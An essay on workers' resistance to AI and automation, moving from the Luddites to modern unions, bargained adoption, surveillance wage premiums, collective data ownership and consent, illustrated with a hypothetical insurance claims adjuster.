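The best-known refusers are the Luddites, English textile workers who began smashing machines in 1811. Historians describe something closer to a labour dispute than to the fear of new technology that the name now suggests. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* recounts how it started in the Nottinghamshire village of Arnold. Framework knitters, who made stockings on machines called frames, broke into workshops, removed wires from the frames and left them in local churches. They would return the wires once employers paid fair prices in cash, hired only men who had served an apprenticeship and stopped using larger frames to make shoddy goods known as "cut-ups". The employers didn't agree, and on 11 March knitters destroyed about 60 frames.

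Stocking frames had been around for two centuries, so the knitters were used to machinery. That November, a group attacked a house in Bulwell. One of them was shot dead, but the others got in and destroyed all the wide frames, leaving the standard ones alone. The account fits Nottinghamshire better than Yorkshire, where cloth finishers attacked shearing frames, which mechanised their skilled work.

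Refusal sometimes delayed new machinery. After attacks on mills in Wiltshire in 1802, most clothiers put off installing new finishing machines for several years. Refusal also worked as a bargaining tactic. Two weeks after the destruction at Arnold, a public meeting resolved to restore the old piece rates, which calmed the knitters for a while. But Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and Luddites in Yorkshire murdered a mill owner.

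Gavin Mueller, a media scholar, wants to revive the tradition. *Decelerate Now* (2020) argues that employers reorganise work so often that workers barely recover from one change before the next, and have no time to organise. The owners then use their profits to weaken workers further. Mueller thinks slowing technology down would give workers a chance to build some power of their own. He says his argument is political, not ethical, so it could justify resisting even a pleasant tool that made workers harder to organise. It goes further than any of the three objections, but it will mainly persuade people who share his opposition to capitalism.

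The sociologist Alex Hanna told Hayes (2026), in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, that "AI is leveraged as a cudgel against the working class". Hanna directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose Luddite Lab helps unions resist automation. DAIR's *Luddite Lab worker resource hub* maintains that AI is displacing workers, but not because it can do their jobs. It is risky to base refusal on AI's incompetence, because current AI can do a lot of skilled office work and the argument gets weaker every year.

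Much of what people now call refusal is closer to a demand for a veto than to total rejection. Mueller told Computer Weekly's *AI interview* that Luddism isn't a flat rejection of technology, and he counts open-source software as a Luddite technology because it protects programmers' independence. DAIR describes its hub as offering "strategies for worker-led governance and oversight of new technology". Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* defines Luddites as people who won't let corporations unilaterally dictate how society uses technology.

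Some artists simply don't want to use generative AI. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) found artists trying to abstain despite growing pressure from employers and from the companies that make their creative software. The study asks whether workers want AI to "augment" them at all. A collective veto wouldn't necessarily help an illustrator who wants to abstain, because her colleagues might vote for the software. She needs a personal right to decline, like the one American screenwriters won, though it wouldn't stop her clients from hiring a faster rival.

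The best argument for refusing now, instead of bargaining later, is that adoption can be hard to reverse. If Ruth's insurer lets its adjusters go and finds five years later that the drafts miss too much fraud, it may have nobody left who can investigate a claim. If it waits and the software turns out to be excellent, it can still buy the software then. This is a better argument for waiting and keeping some skilled staff than for refusing permanently. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if a patient dies years earlier from a cancer that a better tool would have caught.

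### The case for changing who decides

Supporters of bargained adoption think most of the harm comes from who controls the design, so workers should share that control. The TUC argues that this also produces better software, and gives the example of the Legal Aid Agency, which pays British lawyers for publicly funded cases. In 2016 the agency introduced a system to assess barristers' claims, but did not consult the case workers who had been doing this work. The system got 19% of claims wrong, compared with 3% for case workers. A union representative was central to identifying the problem. The case comes from a union source and concerns old software. Current AI would probably make fewer errors, but the people who process claims would still be among the first to notice them.

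Who controls the data can matter more than what the software records. Ehsan and colleagues added a record of plan changes to the cancer specialists' software. Only clinicians could see it, not managers, and the data stayed separate from performance measures. Ruth's insurer collects similar information about her edits and uses it to lower her score.

Redesign also requires that AI can be useful without taking over the skilled work. In *Rebalancing AI*, the economists Acemoğlu and Johnson (2023) argue that between about 1870 and 1970 employers automated old tasks and created new ones at roughly the same rate, and work became better paid and less dangerous. After that, automation sped up and the creation of new tasks slowed. They think AI could continue this pattern or give people at many levels of skill new things to do. If they are right, better designs are possible, but employers won't necessarily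 choose them.

The historical evidence that workers can gain a say over new technology is weak. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), a podcast, the journalist Brian Merchant proposes a "third road" between banning technology and leaving it to employers, in which workers have a real say over how it enters their jobs. He mentions a proposal from the Luddites' time to tax machine-made cloth and use some of the money to support workers. When the host, Jon Bateman, asked where the third road had worked, Merchant pointed to the well-paid car workers of 60 or 70 years ago, but admitted that "we have not gotten this right yet". The Las Vegas housekeepers who won back control of the order in which they cleaned rooms are a small success. But they had a strong union and guests still needed somebody to clean the rooms, whereas workers whom AI could replace completely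 have less bargaining power.

### The case for adoption

Bateman asked Merchant whether the conflict is really between workers and consumers. Professional interpreters are skilled but expensive and hard to schedule, and they tire so quickly that a client sometimes has to hire two. A good translation device would be a great help to someone who can't afford even one. Merchant partly agreed. He had used translation software to order ramen in Japan, but tourists don't hire interpreters to order lunch, so the software took nobody's work. A hospital that replaces its interpreters with software is a harder case. Patients could get translation at any hour, but the software might miss something an interpreter would have caught.

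In 1816 the radical journalist William Cobbett answered worries about displaced workers by telling the Luddites that employers who saved wages by using machines would spend the savings on other work. Earlier events in Lancashire partly supported him. Griffin describes how crowds there burned the first spinning jennies in the late 1760s, but grudgingly accepted the machines once the growing cotton industry employed the people they might have displaced. By 1831 Cobbett had changed his mind about threshing machines, because the farm labourers they displaced were underfed and doing useless work. His 1816 argument holds only if displaced workers can find other work, and even then the new job may need less skill than the old one.

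AI can also relieve people of drudgery. Workers want to hand over many of their tasks, particularly paperwork and scheduling. Mueller replies that efficiency means more output for the same input, so somebody ends up working harder. That often happens, as it did to the technology workers who took up AI voluntarily. But this objection is about who gets the time saved. If Ruth's software does her filing and the insurer lets her spend the extra hour on a disputed fire claim, she does less drudgery without losing any skill.

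Less skilled workers may gain the most from AI. The call-centre assistant helped novices far more than veterans, and someone who could never have qualified as an adjuster under the old system might do the job well with good AI drafts. A ban would protect Ruth partly by keeping that person out of the job.

These are good arguments for AI tools, but they do little to justify algorithmic management. A policyholder gets the money sooner because the program drafts a decision quickly. Scoring Ruth every Friday adds to that benefit only if it helps her work faster or more accurately, which the insurer would have to show.

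### Compared with which jobs?

Most people don't work in a craft workshop, so comparing Ruth's office with one can make AI look unfairly bad. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports that in the OECD's survey of managers, 72% of American firms monitored the speed of work and 55% monitored the content of workers' communications. In a separate survey of American workers, 68% reported at least one form of electronic surveillance, most often cameras. Many people had dull, closely supervised jobs long before language models came to their workplaces.

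The fair comparison is with the job the same person would have had without the AI, so an objection can be strong in one office and weak in another. Ruth would have been investigating eight claims a day for a manager who talked cases over with her, so she has lost a lot. An agent who already reads from a script while a supervisor listens in has little skill to lose, and might prefer software that suggests better answers.

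However, an employer can't defend a bad practice by pointing out that it is common. If it is wrong to time people's calls without asking why they ran over, it was also wrong in 2002. Comparing AI with earlier practice shows how much it adds to the problem, and it probably adds the most in jobs like nursing and claims handling.

### Are skilled workers guarding a privilege?

The Luddites were partly trying to keep other workers out of their trade. Their demand that employers hire only apprenticed men excluded women as well as untrained workers. According to Griffin, one reason they hated wide frames was that employers could replace men with lower-paid women. They also destroyed some standard frames because women operated them or because employers paid reduced rates for the work. Mueller includes "who was allowed to do the work" among the things they fought to control, but says little about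 whom that excluded.

The knitters could reply that employers wanted women because they could pay them less, not because they believed in equality. That is probably true, but the men could have demanded equal rates for women instead of smashing the frames.

The same conflict could arise at Ruth's insurer. Suppose Ruth earns $30 an hour, and the insurer replaces her with a recruit who would otherwise earn $18 and now gets $21 for approving drafts. The recruit gains $3 an hour and the insurer saves $9, before paying for the software. If competition forces the insurer to pass the saving on, policyholders gain too, and Ruth is asking all of them to pay for her skill. If shareholders keep the saving, her demand looks much less selfish. Either way, the recruit has an interest in getting the job, even if it is worse than Ruth's was.

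Only some demands exclude people. A rule that only adjusters with five years' experience may approve claims protects Ruth but excludes Tom. A rule that lets adjusters pause the timer when a caller is in tears helps Ruth, Tom and any future recruit equally. The charge of privilege therefore has little force against demands for decent treatment. It is most serious against demands about de-skilling, because a skill's value to the person who has it depends partly on its scarcity.

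Even a rule that excludes people can be justified if it protects customers, as medical licensing does. The test is whether the skill improves the result. Customers can reasonably refuse to pay for training that no longer makes a difference to them.

### Could employers pay people for the harm?

Economists' standard answer to complaints about unpleasant work is that employers have to pay more to fill jobs people dislike. *Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas, 2025) reviews this theory and the evidence on it. About 40% of Americans' moves between employers are to lower-paying firms, which suggests that people care about more than wages.

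Lewis (2023), in *Worker Voice, Surveillance, and Remote Work*, asked clients of a job centre in Massachusetts to choose repeatedly between two imaginary jobs that differed in pay and conditions. On average, they considered a change from basic weekly monitoring to extensive digital surveillance as bad as a 16% pay cut, but would give up only 3% of their wages to have a union. The choices were hypothetical and respondents' preferences varied a great deal, but *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy* also reports that workers tend to want higher wages for monitored jobs.

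Suppose two insurers offer the same job, and the one without surveillance pays $30 an hour.

1. A surveilled job at wage W is worth 0.84 × W to the average worker.
2. To compete, the surveilling insurer must pay enough that 0.84 × W = $30, so W is about $35.71.
3. Surveillance therefore costs it $5.71 an hour for each adjuster, or about $11,400 over a 2,000-hour year.
4. If surveillance brings in only $4 an hour, the insurer loses money on it and should switch it off.

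In this example the market compensates the workers and gets rid of surveillance that isn't worth its cost, so no union or law is necessary.

Employers have to compensate workers for surveillance only if the workers can leave. *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* (Naidu and Dube, 2024) reports that perhaps 20% to 30% of workers would leave after a 10% pay cut. Others stay because job hunting is hard, or because they have a short commute or colleagues they like. If adjusters reacted to surveillance as they would to a 16% pay cut, and departures rose in proportion, between 32 and 48 out of 100 would quit. The other 52 to 68 would stay without compensation. The insurer could also fill some of the vacancies with people who mind surveillance less, without raising pay for those who hate it.

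The premium is most visible where workers have several offers. Mas describes a study of new biology PhDs who each had more than one job offer. The jobs that gave them more freedom to do science paid less, so employers offering less freedom were in effect paying a premium. Most workers don't have several offers. Across the economy, jobs with better conditions tend to pay more. This pattern doesn't disprove the theory, because highly skilled people may get both good pay and good conditions. The estimates are also notoriously unreliable, as Lavetti (2023) agrees in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*. But this pattern does mean that people in the worst conditions can't count on a premium.

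In Naidu and Dube's research at Walmart, employees cared more about dignity at work when their wages were higher. An employer with the power to hold down pay may therefore also face less demand for respectful treatment.

The premium also fails to compensate workers when nobody can see the harm in advance. The cancer specialists in Ehsan and colleagues' study began to worry about their intuition only after months of good performance figures. Suppose Ruth's insurer offers her an extra $1.50 an hour to work with the drafting program, and she earns an extra $6,000 over two years. Then she loses her job and finds that other insurers, which would once have paid her $30 an hour, will now pay only $24 because she is out of practice. She loses $12,000 a year, so after six months she has lost as much as she gained from the premium. This could happen without the insurer deceiving her, since it may not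 have foreseen the harm either.

Payment for training data has a different flaw. After Cullen and colleagues told American workers that records of their work could train AI, 70% supported a right to sell their own data individually. In the researchers' mathematical model, such sales could leave workers worse off than if the AI didn't exist. If Ruth and nine colleagues all make similar corrections, the insurer doesn't need everyone's. An adjuster who refuses to sell gives up the money while the program learns from the others anyway, so they all sell cheaply and lose bargaining power. In the extreme case, where the workers are identical and their data is interchangeable, they get none of the gains from the AI.

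In the model, workers avoid this by owning the data collectively, because the insurer gets nothing until it reaches a deal with all of them. The model leaves out disagreements among the workers, which could be serious if Ruth's corrections are much better than Tom's. Still, it shows that even people who want compensation and don't want to refuse AI may need the power to refuse it together.

### Can consent make dehumanising treatment acceptable?

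Suppose none of these problems applies. Ruth understands exactly what the surveillance involves, has a good offer elsewhere, and chooses the job at $35.71. She can hardly complain afterwards about the monitoring or the pace. Some people in Lewis's experiment probably barely minded surveillance, and banning such jobs would take away an offer they prefer.

Asking for her agreement also changes how the employer treats her. A firm that explains the timer, offers her more money and accepts a refusal treats her as someone whose decision counts, which is part of what workers who object to dehumanisation demand. The change is smaller if she agrees once and can never raise the matter again, because she would then have consented to having no say, which is the problem on Jütten's account of reification.

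Extra pay does less to make up for contempt. If a manager calls staff "heads" but the job pays $5 an hour above the going rate, Ruth may sensibly stay. The extra $5 makes up for her unpleasant days, but the manager is still wrong to think of her that way.

Economists have argued over whether governments need to regulate dangerous work if wages already reflect the danger. Mas gives two reasons why they might. Workers may not know the risks, and legal standards give them protections they would otherwise have to bargain for, which leaves unions free to bargain over pay. Both reasons could also support a minimum standard of treatment, such as a right to explain a bad score to somebody who can change it. Without the standard, the workers who most needed the money would be the most likely to sell that right. This minimum would cost an employer far less than a ban on scoring, and workers could still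 accept a fast pace or a dull job for higher wages.

Ruth can also consent only for herself. If she accepts the timer for an extra $5.71 an hour, she will have a reason to hurry bereaved policyholders off the phone, though they haven't agreed to the timer and get none of the money.
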